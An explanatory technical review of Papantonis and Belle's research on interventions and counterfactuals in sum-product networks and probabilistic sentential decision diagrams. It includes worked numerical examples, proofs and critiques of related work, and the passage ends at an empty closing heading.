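# Papantonis and Belle on interventions, counterfactuals and prior constraints in tractable probabilistic models

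## Sum-product networks and causal questions

Ioannis Papantonis and Vaishak Belle, computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether probabilistic models built for fast, exact calculation can also be used to reason about cause and effect. Such models are called tractable because the time needed to compute a probability grows only in proportion to the model's size. Papantonis and Belle assumed they had only a model learned from data, converted it into a causal graph, and worked out what the graph implied about acting on one of its variables. They concluded that these models are mostly unsuitable for causal reasoning. In the sum-product network (SPN), forcing one variable to a value does not change the probabilities of the others. A second kind of model, based on logical formulas, does only slightly better.

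KR2ML (2019), a workshop held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 13 December 2019, lists a first version of *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* among its accepted papers. In January 2020, Papantonis and Belle posted two preprints, the paper on interventions and *On Constraint Definability in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Papantonis and Belle, 2020). The second covers a related problem, how to make a model satisfy a constraint its builder already knows, such as the independence of two variables. *Closed-Form Results for Prior Constraints in Sum-Product Networks* (Papantonis and Belle, 2021), published in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* on 8 April 2021, narrowed that work to SPNs. *Transparency* (Papantonis, 2023), a doctoral thesis, presents both lines of work as attempts to make models that many people regard as black boxes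 more transparent.

### Why exact inference is hard

Causal reasoning of this kind usually starts from a Bayesian network, a directed graph without cycles that has one node for each variable. The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives a small example with an arrow from A to B. A is true with probability 0.3, and B is true with probability 0.1 when A is true and 0.8 when A is false. Multiplying the table entries gives the joint probabilities: 0.03 that both are true, 0.27 that only A is true, 0.56 that only B is true and 0.14 that neither is true. The probability that B is false is the sum of the two cases in which it is false, 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

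A table of the joint distribution of thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion rows, and finding the probability that one variable is true means adding up half of them. Algorithms can often avoid most of that work by using the shape of the graph. The junction-tree method, for example, takes time polynomial in the size of the graph but exponential in its treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. According to *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012), Cooper showed in 1990 that inference is NP-hard in general, and Roth showed in 1996 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm runs in polynomial time on every network.

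The usual approach is to learn a graph and then look for an efficient way to compute with it. In *Sum-Product Networks*, Poon and Domingos (2012) proposed learning the efficient computation itself, as a network of additions and multiplications. Exact inference on a small sum-product network (SPN) is guaranteed to take little computation, but many distributions have no SPN of manageable size, as Poon and Domingos concede. Whether the distributions that do are enough for practical problems is an empirical question.

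### Building one by hand

Take two yes-or-no variables with invented numbers. X1 means that a person smokes, X2 that the person has lung inflammation. The model is an equal mixture of two groups of people:

| | Weight | Pr(X1) | Pr(X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Component 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Within each component, the two variables are independent. As an SPN, this mixture is a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has four leaves, one for each variable in each component, and each leaf is a distribution over that variable. The middle layer has two product nodes, one per component. Each multiplies the values of its two leaves, which represents independence. The top layer is the root, a sum node that multiplies each product's value by its weight of 0.5 and adds the results, which represents the mixture. Larger SPNs have more layers and reuse parts of the graph,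 but they contain only these three kinds of node.

A query is one pass from the leaves to the root. To find the probability that a person smokes, set the X1 leaves to their probabilities of smoking, 0.9 and 0.2. The query leaves X2 open, so both X2 leaves take the value 1. The products are then 0.9 and 0.2, and the root gives

Pr(X1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The same pass with X1 open and X2 fixed gives

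Pr(X2) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

With both fixed, the products are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so

Pr(X1, X2) = 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.325.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two such results, and so takes two passes:

Pr(X2 | X1) = 0.325 / 0.55 ≈ 0.59.

Each pass visits every link in the graph once, so its running time is linear in the size of the model. Setting a leaf to 1 replaces summing over a variable's values, and this shortcut is safe only if the graph obeys two rules. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020), in their survey *Sum-product networks*, state them as completeness (all children of a sum node cover the same variables) and decomposability (the children of a product node share no variable). For example, multiplying the first component's smoking leaf by itself breaks decomposability. The two possible values of X1 then get 0.81 and 0.01, which total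 0.82, but a pass with X1 left open would still return 1.

The guarantee is also limited to joint, marginal and conditional probabilities. París and colleagues point out that finding the most probable assignment of all the unobserved variables is NP-complete for SPNs in general.

In the example, smoking and inflammation are independent within each component, yet the probability of inflammation is 0.59 for smokers and 0.40 for the whole population. The dependence comes entirely from the sum node, which Poon and Domingos interpret as an unobserved variable whose value selects a component. The two components are equally likely before any observation. Learning that a person smokes raises the probability of the first component to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Inflammation has probability 0.7 in the first component and 0.1 in the second, so its probability for a smoker is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or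 about 0.59.

The components don't have to be known in advance. One widely used learning algorithm, which Papantonis and Belle describe, finds them by repeatedly splitting the data table, without testing for causal relationships. Where tests find groups of variables that look independent, the algorithm separates their columns and creates a product node. Otherwise, it clusters the rows and creates a sum node, weighting each cluster by its share of those rows.

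### The network polynomial

The same model can be written out flat, with one term for each joint assignment. Give each variable two indicators: x1 equals 1 if smoking is compatible with what has been observed and 0 otherwise, and x̄1 does the same for not smoking; x2 and x̄2 work alike for inflammation. The example then becomes

0.325·x1·x2 + 0.225·x1·x̄2 + 0.075·x̄1·x2 + 0.375·x̄1·x̄2.

This is the network polynomial. Its first coefficient is the joint probability given earlier, and we calculate the others the same way. For smokers without inflammation, the coefficient is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.225. The indicators determine which terms we add. To find the probability of smoking, we set x1 to 1 and x̄1 to 0, and leave both inflammation indicators at 1. The remaining terms, 0.325 and 0.225, add up to 0.55.

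Darwiche, whose idea this was and whose work on it dates back to at least 2003, distinguished the canonical form above from factored forms of the same polynomial. The SPN is a factored form:

0.5·(0.9·x1 + 0.1·x̄1)·(0.7·x2 + 0.3·x̄2) + 0.5·(0.2·x1 + 0.8·x̄1)·(0.1·x2 + 0.9·x̄2).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the original four terms. Factoring saves nothing with two variables, but with twenty, the canonical form has 1,048,576 terms, while a mixture of two components needs only forty leaves. Each distribution has only one canonical form but can have several factored forms, so the same probabilities may have both a compact SPN and a needlessly large one. Much of the work in learning SPNs goes into finding a compact one.

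The polynomial is now used beyond the particular models it came from. *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) treats it as the standard object computed by probabilistic circuits, the broader family that includes SPNs. The paper includes a proof that marginals take linear time on any circuit that represents the polynomial, whatever the circuit's internal structure. The polynomial also matters to Papantonis and Belle because it gives each probability as an explicit expression in the model's weights, which they need to turn prior knowledge into equations.

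### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Everything so far concerns observation. The figure of 0.59 is the rate of inflammation among people who happen to smoke. A doctor may instead want to know how common inflammation would be if everyone were made to smoke, or whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy if they had not smoked.

Darwiche describes a "what-if" analysis on the polynomial, but it does not cover such cases because it only replaces one observation with another. Suppose that the evidence is a smoker with inflammation, which has probability 0.325. Differentiating the polynomial with respect to x̄1 gives 0.075, the probability of observing a non-smoker with inflammation instead. This is different from the probability that a smoker would have inflammation after quitting.

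An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside and so cuts the arrows into it. The usual influences on smoking no longer matter, because someone has fixed it. In a Bayesian network whose arrows are causal, the joint probability is a product with one table entry for each variable, and intervening on a variable A removes A's own entry. Dividing does exactly that, which gives the formula that Papantonis and Belle take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

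Pr(all other variables | do(A = a)) = Pr(all other variables, A = a) / Pr(A = a | parents of A).

The formula gives different answers for the example under two causal graphs. In the first, smoking causes inflammation and has no parents. The denominator is Pr(X1) = 0.55, so the probability of inflammation under do(X1 = 1) is 0.325/0.55, or 0.59, the same as under observation. In the second, inflammation causes smoking. The denominator becomes Pr(X1 | X2) = 0.325/0.40 = 0.8125, so the probability is 0.325/0.8125, or 0.40, and making people smoke has no effect on their lungs. The second graph is medically odd, but it fits the four joint probabilities as well as the first, so no calculation on those probabilities can rule it out.

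The distribution alone is therefore not enough to answer interventional queries. Papantonis and Belle say in their 2021 article that it is, which is too strong. In their 2020 preprint they are more careful, adding that one must also specify the parents of the intervened variable. The formula also assumes that the data include those parents, so a hidden cause of both smoking and inflammation would need separate treatment.

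A node in a Bayesian network is a variable, and an arrow can represent a causal influence endorsed by an expert, whereas a node in an SPN is a probability function, and its links show how a calculation runs. In 2020, París and colleagues noted that people can build Bayesian networks from causal knowledge, from data, or from both, but that neither option involving causal knowledge existed for SPNs.

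A counterfactual query goes further than an intervention because it concerns a case where something has already happened. It needs a structural equation model, in which an equation determines each variable inside the model from its parents and outside factors, and only the outside factors are random. For the first causal story, one could write X1 = U1, where the outside factor U1 equals 1 with probability 0.55. For inflammation, let U2 be a person's resistance, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A smoker develops inflammation if U2 is below 0.591, and a non-smoker does if it is below 0.167. These thresholds are the conditional probabilities in the example, 0.325/0.55 and 0.075/0.45, so the model reproduces all four joint probabilities.

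Consider a smoker with inflammation. Would this person have had it without smoking? Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Update the outside factors on the evidence. The person smokes and is ill, so U2 must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.591.
2. Change the equation. Replace X1 = U1 with X1 = 0 and leave the equation for inflammation alone.
3. Recompute. A non-smoker is ill if U2 is below 0.167, and given the first step this has probability 0.167/0.591, or about 0.28.

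Under a plain intervention, do(X1 = 0), the figure would be 0.17. The counterfactual figure is higher because it includes information about this person's resistance, inferred from their illness in the first step.

That result depends on the equations, and knowing the correct arrows isn't enough to determine them. Suppose each person instead has two unrelated resistances, one that matters only to smokers and another that matters only to non-smokers, with the same thresholds as before. Every joint probability and the effect of every intervention stay the same, so neither a survey nor a randomised trial could distinguish the two models. But a smoker's illness now gives no information about the second resistance, and the answer to the counterfactual drops from 0.28 to 0.17.

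## Why interventions have no effect in a converted sum-product network

Intervening on a variable requires knowing which causal arrows to cut, and an SPN has none. Papantonis and Belle therefore used a method from *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015) to convert an SPN into a Bayesian network with the same probabilities.

### Turning sum nodes into hidden causes

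The conversion starts from an SPN in normal form. It must be complete and decomposable, the weights at each sum node must add up to 1, and each leaf must cover a single yes-or-no variable. Rewriting an SPN in this form can enlarge it, at most to the order of its original size squared. The algorithm then builds a graph in three steps:

1. Create a node for each observed variable.
2. Create a latent variable, meaning one that never appears in the data, for each sum node. It has one value for each child of the sum node, and the weights are the probabilities of those values.
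3. Draw an arrow from each latent variable to every observed variable that lies below its sum node.

There are no other arrows, so the graph has only two layers, however deep the SPN was. An observed variable in a deep SPN can have many latent parents, and an ordinary probability table would need a row for every combination of their values. Zhao and colleagues instead store each table as a decision diagram, which leaves out parents that make no difference in a given context. For example, once the root has selected one child, sum nodes that lie only under its other children no longer matter. The size of the Bayesian network therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of variables times the size of the SPN. Another algorithm recovers the SPN from the Bayesian network, sometimes in a smaller form, so the conversion preserves the probabilities.

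The smoking example is already in normal form. Its only sum node is the root, which becomes a latent variable H with two equally likely values. Arrows run from H to smoking (X1) and inflammation (X2), whose conditional probability tables hold the probabilities from the sum-product network's leaves. If the arrows are read as causal, the graph describes two unobserved kinds of people. A person's kind affects both smoking and inflammation, but neither affects the other.

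Zhao and colleagues noticed that the observed variables in their graphs have no direct links and are correlated only through hidden ancestors. They still hoped that researchers could use the graphs to study "probabilistic dependencies and causal relationships" between the variables of the original SPN. Papantonis and Belle quote that sentence and prove that the graphs can't be used to study the causal relationships.

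### The proof

Let X be any set of observed variables in the converted graph, and R the remaining observed variables. The theorem is that

Pr(R | do(X = x)) = Pr(R).

Papantonis and Belle derive this result from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for simplifying expressions that contain interventions. Under one of these rules, we can drop do(x) if X is independent of everything else in the query once the arrows into X are removed. In the converted graph no arrows leave X, so removing the incoming ones disconnects it from every other variable, and do(x) can be dropped.

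The same result follows from the formula for interventions, without the do-calculus:

1. The joint probability of the latent variables h and the observed values x and r is Pr(h) × Pr(x | h) × Pr(r | h).
2. Intervening on X removes its own factor, Pr(x | h), and leaves Pr(h) × Pr(r | h). The value x has disappeared, because X is not a parent of any other variable.
3. Now ignore X instead of intervening on it, by summing the joint probability over every possible x. The factor Pr(x | h) sums to 1, which again leaves Pr(h) × Pr(r | h).
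4. The two expressions are equal for every h, so they remain equal after summing over h.

In the example, observing that a person smokes makes the first component more likely, but forcing the person to smoke gives no information about their component. The weights stay at 0.5, and

Pr(X2 | do(X1 = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Forcing the person not to smoke also gives 0.40. A graph with an arrow from smoking to inflammation and the same joint distribution gives 0.59 for people made to smoke and 0.17 for people kept from smoking. Smoking therefore has an effect of 42 percentage points in this graph and no effect in the converted graph.

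### Selective networks

Papantonis and Belle extended the theorem to selective SPNs, in which any complete assignment of the observed variables makes at most one child of each sum node non-zero. The data then reveal which child a sum node has selected, so its latent variable is no longer really hidden, but interventions still have no effect. They used a different conversion here, from *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz and colleagues, 2016). It can also add arrows between latent variables, but it adds none out of observed variables, so the same proof applies.

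The smoking example has a selective version that splits people by whether they smoke. The root gives weight 0.55 to smokers, whose probability of inflammation is 0.59, and weight 0.45 to non-smokers, whose probability is 0.17. The conversion turns the root into a latent variable H that always matches X1 (smoking), with arrows to X1 and X2 (inflammation). Forcing X1 to 1 leaves the probability of inflammation at 0.40, whereas forcing H to its "smoker" value would raise it to 0.59.

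Merging H with X1 would not show that smoking causes inflammation. Another selective SPN for the same distribution splits people by inflammation, with weights of 0.40 and 0.60, and the same merger there would produce an arrow from inflammation to smoking. A learning algorithm could find either SPN, so the one it finds is not evidence about which variable is the cause.

### A faulty conversion and ambiguous data

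The figure of 0.40 reflects a fault in the conversion, which rules out any effect regardless of the probabilities. Even if every smoker had inflammation and no non-smoker did, the converted graph would still have a latent variable pointing at both smoking and inflammation, and making everyone smoke would still not change the rate of inflammation. If the example's four joint probabilities came from a large trial that randomly assigned 55% of participants to smoke, smoking would be the only plausible explanation for the gap between the 59% and 17% inflammation rates, but the conversion would still give 0.40.

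Even a conversion without this fault could not resolve the ambiguity of observational data. The four joint probabilities are consistent with an arrow in either direction or with a hidden common cause. An algorithm given only the SPN receives the same input in all these cases, so it must give the same answer, which will sometimes be wrong.

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, respond to the negative result by noting that nobody has proved that a useful conversion cannot exist. The theorems do cover only particular conversions, but the smoking example rules out any conversion that always gives the correct causal answer from the distribution alone. With three or more variables, the data can sometimes narrow down the possible causal structures. If two variables are independent but become dependent once we know the value of a third, this suggests that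 both cause the third. Papantonis and Belle propose using methods for learning causal relations when training tractable models.

They also write that converting the circuit to a Bayesian network loses information about how the variables interact. This is a good description of an SPN compiled from a causal network. But an SPN learned from observations of smoking and inflammation never contained the direction of the arrow between them, so the conversion could not have lost it.

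### Better conversions

Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2020), in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation*, criticized the earlier conversions for a different reason, that they produce too many latent variables and arrows. Their algorithm, SPN2BN, assumes that the SPN was compiled from a Bayesian network by summing out its variables one at a time, children before parents, and that the labels of some variables were then removed. Summing out a single variable can leave a group of sum nodes at the same level of the SPN, all covering the same observed variables. SPN2BN creates one latent variable for each such group instead of one for each sum node.

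Butz and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each produce an observation. Their chain has three hidden states and compiles to an SPN with five sum nodes. The 2015 conversion turns these into five latent variables, while SPN2BN creates three and recovers the original chain. In general, SPN2BN recovers every arrow of the assumed original network and may add others. Compiling and converting the result again adds no more arrows.

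This graph is more useful for interventions on hidden states, because forcing the first state of the chain to a value can change the later states and what they produce. But every arrow in an SPN2BN graph starts at a latent variable, so observed variables again have no outgoing arrows and the no-effect proof still holds. For the smoking example, SPN2BN gives the same graph as the 2015 conversion and the same value of 0.40.

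Any causal information in the output comes from the assumed original network. If someone compiled the SPN from a causal graph, SPN2BN can recover part of that graph. But if an algorithm learned the SPN by splitting a data table, there was no original network, and the arrows between latent variables follow the order of the splits.

Papantonis and Belle (2023) returned to these conversions in *Transparency in Sum-Product Network Decompilation*. They studied how transparent the resulting Bayesian networks are and how useful they are for causal tasks, then proposed a new algorithm to address the limitations they found. Papantonis's thesis describes the new transformations as accurately uncovering the models' internal representations. But a conversion could reveal exactly how an SPN computes its probabilities without providing a way to choose between the possible causal graphs for smoking and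 inflammation.

### Supplying the causal knowledge

Zečević and colleagues accepted that the 2015 conversion is useless for interventions and avoided conversion. Their interventional SPN (iSPN) combines a neural network with an SPN. The user deletes the arrows into the intervened variable from the causal graph, then gives the neural network the resulting graph as a grid of zeros and ones that marks the remaining arrows. The neural network calculates the SPN's parameters from this grid, and the SPN then answers queries in the usual way. A different intervention changes the grid and therefore the parameters.

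Training an iSPN also requires data from interventions. Zečević and colleagues invented a model called Causal Health, in which age affects food habits, both affect health, and health affects mobility. To intervene on food habits, they assigned the habits to simulated people at random, which removes the influence of age, and let health and mobility change accordingly. The training set mixed samples from several interventions with samples from the unmodified model.

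They tested the method on Causal Health, which has four variables, and on three standard benchmarks with five, five and eight variables. In each test they randomised one variable and compared the predicted distributions of the others with the true ones. The table gives the average error over the four data sets, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. MADE and MDN are neural networks for estimating distributions.

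| Variable randomised | iSPN | MADE | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.001 | 0.588 | 0.178 |
| V2 | 0.007 | 0.108 | 0.263 |
| V3 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.184 |
| V4 | 0.013 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

The iSPN had the smallest error in every row, though MADE came close for V3 and MADE's results varied widely (for V1, the standard deviation was as large as the average). In a separate test of average treatment effects, the iSPN matched the causal inference package DoWhy. Both handled cases with a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, while the simple regression in the CausalML package gave wrong answers in those cases.

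The method also keeps most of the speed of an ordinary SPN. Once the neural network has set the parameters for an intervention, each query about that intervention takes time linear in the size of the SPN.

These results are good evidence that an SPN can represent the effects of interventions, but not that it can work out those effects from observational data, because the proof that an iSPN can represent any intervention assumes both the altered graph and data from the altered system. In the smoking example, an iSPN would need records of people who had been made to smoke. It would then learn whatever proportion of them developed inflammation, whether that was 59% or 40%. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that causal inference usually tries to use only observational data. They mention an alternative in which the user supplies a valid set of variables to adjust for, but choosing that set also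 requires causal knowledge.

A known causal graph can make interventional data unnecessary, provided that the observational data cover all the relevant variables. One can compile the graph into a circuit and keep a record of which numbers came from which table. If smoking causes inflammation, the example compiles to

0.55·x1·(0.59·x2 + 0.41·x̄2) + 0.45·x̄1·(0.17·x2 + 0.83·x̄2).

The numbers 0.55 and 0.45 make up the table for smoking. Replacing them with 1 and 0 makes everyone smoke. Setting x2 to 1 and x̄2 to 0 then gives 0.59 in a single pass.

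This is the same circuit as the selective SPN that splits people by smoking, for which the conversion gave 0.40. The only difference is that we now know the root weights belong to smoking itself and not to a hidden common cause. Papantonis and Belle similarly say that anyone who had the original Bayesian network would use it for the causal reasoning.

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) takes this route, with a circuit compiled from a known causal graph. Benjie Wang's doctoral thesis at Oxford also considers modellers who know less. Wang builds circuits for three situations: the modeller has the full causal graph, has only the observational distribution and a formula for calculating the desired effect from it, or is unsure which graph is correct. In each situation, the circuits answer certain causal queries exactly and efficiently, but Wang also identifies limits that make a fully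 general tractable causal model doubtful.

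## Counterfactuals from logical circuits and counterfactual explanations

Papantonis and Belle also examined the probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a tractable model built on a logical formula that defines which combinations of values are possible. They used this formula to construct a causal model that can answer counterfactual questions.

### Four courses and three rules

Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, introduced PSDDs with the example of a computer science department that teaches Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). Three rules limit what students can take:

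- Every student takes Probability or Logic, or both.
- AI students must take Probability.
- Knowledge Representation students must take AI or Logic.

Nine of the sixteen combinations of courses obey these rules. A PSDD gives the other seven a probability of exactly zero, and its remaining probabilities come from data, here the records of 100 students:

| Courses taken | Students | Probability in the PSDD |
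|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6.0% |
| P, A | 54 | 54.0% |
| K, P, A | 10 | 10.0% |
| L | 5 | 3.6% |
| L, P | 1 | 1.8% |
| L, P, A | 0 | 0.6% |
| L, K | 13 | 14.4% |
| L, K, P | 8 | 7.2% |
| L, K, P, A | 3 | 2.4% |

The PSDD computes these probabilities through a series of choices. The root divides students into those who take Knowledge Representation without Logic (probability 0.1), those who take Logic (0.3) and those who take neither (0.6), and further choices divide each group. Of the 30 Logic students, 24 take Knowledge Representation and 18 skip Probability, so the probability of taking just Logic and Knowledge Representation is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. The model's structure makes Knowledge Representation independent of Probability and AI among Logic students, so it gives a probability of 0.6% to a combination that no student in the data chose.

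Each choice is a decision node with the logical form (p1 ∧ s1) ∨ … ∨ (pk ∧ sk), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The primes p1, …, pk are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and each has its own probability. The subs s1, …, sk describe what can follow. A student's record determines which prime is true, so the choice involves no hidden variable, unlike the choice at a sum node in an ordinary SPN.

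### From the formula to a causal graph

Papantonis and Belle turn a PSDD into a structural equation model with a procedure they call Algorithm 1:

1. Create a variable for the whole formula and one for each of its parts, down to the individual courses.
2. Draw an arrow from each part to the larger part that contains it.
3. Add a hidden variable H, with an arrow to every course.

Augmented variables are the variables that stand for parts of the formula. The course example has ten, X1 to X10. X1 means "takes both Probability and AI", and X5 means "takes neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation". X9 is true when X1 and X5 are both true, so it describes a student who takes Probability and AI but not the other two courses. X10 stands for the whole formula and is true when X7, X8 or X9 is true.

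H is a list with one entry for each course, and each course copies its entry, so A = H1, L = H2, K = H3 and P = H4. Each possible list has the probability that the PSDD assigns to the matching combination of courses. Theorem 7, which states that the causal model and the PSDD have the same distribution over the courses, follows directly. All the randomness is in H, and the equations determine everything else from its value. Without H, the graph would make the four courses independent. Papantonis and Belle admit that a single H is the opposite extreme because it connects all four, and suggest using independence tests to replace it with several smaller hidden variables.

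No arrow runs from one course to another, directly or through the augmented variables. Theorem 8 therefore implies, as it does for SPNs, that forcing a student to take one course does not change the probabilities of the others.

This leads to combinations that the department forbids. In the table, 82% of students take Probability. If we force everyone to take AI, that figure stays at 82%, and the remaining 18%, who had taken only Logic (3.6%) or only Logic and Knowledge Representation (14.4%), now take AI without Probability. The PSDD gives this combination a probability of zero, but the causal model enforces the rules only through the distribution of H, which an intervention on AI bypasses. A real department would have to enrol these students in Probability as well, or waive its rule.

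### A counterfactual about one student

Suppose that a student does not fit the description X9. How likely is it that they would have fitted it if they had taken AI? Papantonis and Belle answer with Pearl's three-step procedure:

1. Update H on the evidence. Removing the students who fit X9 leaves 46% of the probability.
2. Replace the equation A = H1 with A = 1.
3. Recompute X9. It is now true for anyone who takes Probability but neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation. Among the remaining students, these are the 6% who took Probability alone.

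The answer is 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. Related questions have quite different answers:

- The share of all students who fit X9 is Pr(X9) = 0.54.
- Among students who chose AI, it is Pr(X9 | A = 1) = 0.54/0.67 ≈ 0.81.
- If everyone had to take AI, it would be Pr(X9 | do(A = 1)) = 0.60, made up of the 54% who already fit and the 6% who took Probability alone.

Papantonis and Belle compare 0.13 with the first two figures and conclude that counterfactuals non-trivially extend what a PSDD can express. However, much of the gap arises because the evidence excludes the 54% of students who already fit. The intervention itself raises the overall share by only six percentage points.

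The answer also depends on Algorithm 1's assumption that taking AI would not affect a student's other choices. If AI led some students to take Knowledge Representation, fewer would fit X9. The forbidden combinations cause no error here, because everyone who skips Probability takes Logic, and adding Probability to their courses would still not make them fit X9.

In another example, Papantonis and Belle give a formula but no number for the probability that a student who does not take both Probability and AI would have taken both had they taken Probability. From the table, this probability is zero, because the student would already have to be taking AI without Probability, which no student does.

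The formula that Papantonis and Belle gave to Algorithm 1 also contains a mistake. Kisa and colleagues' diagram leaves some courses open, such as Knowledge Representation for Logic students, but the 2020 formula appears to treat them as fixed. It covers only four of the nine permitted combinations, which together have 80.8% of the probability. X10 should be true for every student but is false for 19.2% of them, including those who take only Probability, on whom the figure of 0.13 depends. In the correct formula, the part for students who take neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation requires Probability and leaves AI open, so Algorithm 1 would not create X9. We can define X9 by hand, and the answer is still 0.13, because the calculation uses only the PSDD's probabilities and the equations for the courses.

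### The error in Theorem 9

Papantonis and Belle considered interventions on the augmented variables more promising than interventions on the courses. Their Theorem 9 states that for any two augmented variables X and Y,

Pr(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Pr(Y = y, X = x).

This equation can't be true in general. After an intervention, the probabilities of all possible values of Y must add up to 1, but the right-hand side adds up to Pr(X = x), which is 1 only if X was already certain to equal x.

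Forcing X9 to be true is a simple way to test the theorem. X10 is true whenever X9 is, so the probability of X10 should become 1, but the theorem gives 0.54. Another augmented variable, X3, means "takes Knowledge Representation but not Logic". No path of arrows leads from X9 to X3, so the probability of X3 should stay at 0.10, but the theorem gives zero.

The theorem's formula can sometimes look correct. When X9 is forced to be false, it correctly gives a probability of 0.268 that X10 is true, but it gives 0.192 instead of 0.732 that X10 is false.

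The mistake is in Papantonis and Belle's proof, which adjusts for the parents of X. It averages Pr(Y = y | X = x, parents) over the parents' possible values, weighting each by its probability. But the parents determine X, so some of their values are incompatible with X = x. Conditioning on X = x and those values means dividing by zero, so the probability is undefined, but the proof sets it to zero. The correct method is to replace the equation for X with the constant x, recompute Y for each value of H, and add up the probabilities of the values of H that give Y = y.

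The practical meaning of an intervention on an augmented variable is also unclear. Papantonis and Belle say that forcing X1 to be false amounts to several interventions on Probability and AI, because three combinations of the two courses make it false. But cutting the arrows into X1 changes neither course. A student who takes both would still take both, even though a false X1 means that they do not. To make X1 false in reality, someone would have to choose one of the three combinations, and the model gives no basis for that choice. Augmented variables are more useful as outcomes of an intervention on a course, as in the calculation of 0.13, which does not rely on Theorem 9.

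### Counterfactuals in ProbLog

Belle returned to causal counterfactuals in later work on ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with facts that are true with given probabilities. The programmer specifies the direction of cause and effect by writing the rules. As in Algorithm 1, the randomness comes from external variables, here the probabilistic facts, and the rules determine everything else.

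The established method, the twin network, makes two copies of the rules, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Both copies share the same random facts. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, use only one copy. They delete the rules that define the intervened variable and replace it with its fixed value in other rules. On randomly generated programs about finding a path through a graph, this reduced average running time by about 35%.

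The saving comes with a loss of accuracy that Habib and colleagues do not mention. Their algorithm applies the evidence to the rewritten program, which no longer represents what actually happened. In the course example, the rewritten rule makes X9 true for anyone who takes Probability but neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation. The algorithm uses the same variable for the evidence that X9 is false and the question of whether X9 would be true, so it returns zero. A twin network uses separate variables and returns 0.13.

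Their proof of correctness uses separate copies for the evidence and the intervention, so it does not establish that the single-copy algorithm is correct. The experiments measured program size and speed but did not check the answers. Using a single copy is safe when the intervention cannot affect the evidence, but many counterfactual questions are about an outcome that has already occurred and that the intervention might have changed.

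### Explaining a classifier's decision

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in research on explaining AI systems, where a counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change a classifier's decision. The last technical contribution of Papantonis's thesis is a method for finding such changes. In *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022), Papantonis and Belle apply the idea to decision trees, random forests and Bayesian network classifiers.

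They start by writing the classifier as a polynomial whose variables are all 0 or 1. One of their examples is a small decision tree with two numerical features, which we can call s and t. If s is at most 10, the tree assigns class 1 when t is at most 50. If s is above 10, it assigns class 1 only when t is at most 20. Let a, b and c equal 1 when s ≤ 10, t ≤ 50 and t ≤ 20 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The inputs in class 0 are those for which

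a·(1 − b) + (1 − a)·(1 − c) = 1.

The polynomial has one term for each path through the tree that ends in class 0. Unlike the network polynomial of an SPN, whose coefficients are probabilities, it represents only the classifier's decision.

The next step is to write the problem as an integer linear program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. The products above are not linear, but the product of two 0/1 variables equals 1 exactly when their sum is 2. Papantonis and Belle therefore replace each product with a constraint on a sum and add a switch, δ, to select which term must equal 1.

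Suppose that the input has s ≤ 10 and t between 20 and 50, so that a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The tree puts it in class 1. To find the cheapest change to class 0, the program minimizes

w1·(1 − a) + w2·c + w3·(1 − b)

subject to

a + (1 − b) ≥ 2·δ1, (1 − a) + (1 − c) ≥ 2·δ2, and δ1 + δ2 = 1.

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are the penalties for changing a, c and b. Selecting the first term means raising t above 50, with penalty w3. Selecting the second means raising s above 10, with penalty w1. If w3 is smaller than w1, the explanation is "t above 50", which covers infinitely many inputs.

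The published method for single trees can produce contradictory solutions. If t starts at or below 20 and all the weights are equal, the optimal solution changes b but not c, which requires t to be both above 50 and at most 20. Papantonis and Belle add constraints to prevent such contradictions in random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but say that a single tree does not need them. This tree needs one because it tests t twice, and adding the constraint c ≤ b solves the problem.

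Papantonis and Belle represent a Bayesian network classifier as an SPN and derive the polynomial from it. In the worst case, the polynomial has exponentially many terms, since each combination of input values may need its own. They shorten it by merging terms that differ in a single factor. For example, if an input belongs to class 0 whenever its first two features are 1, whatever the third is, one term can replace two. Merging helps more when some features often make others irrelevant.

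### What the explanations show

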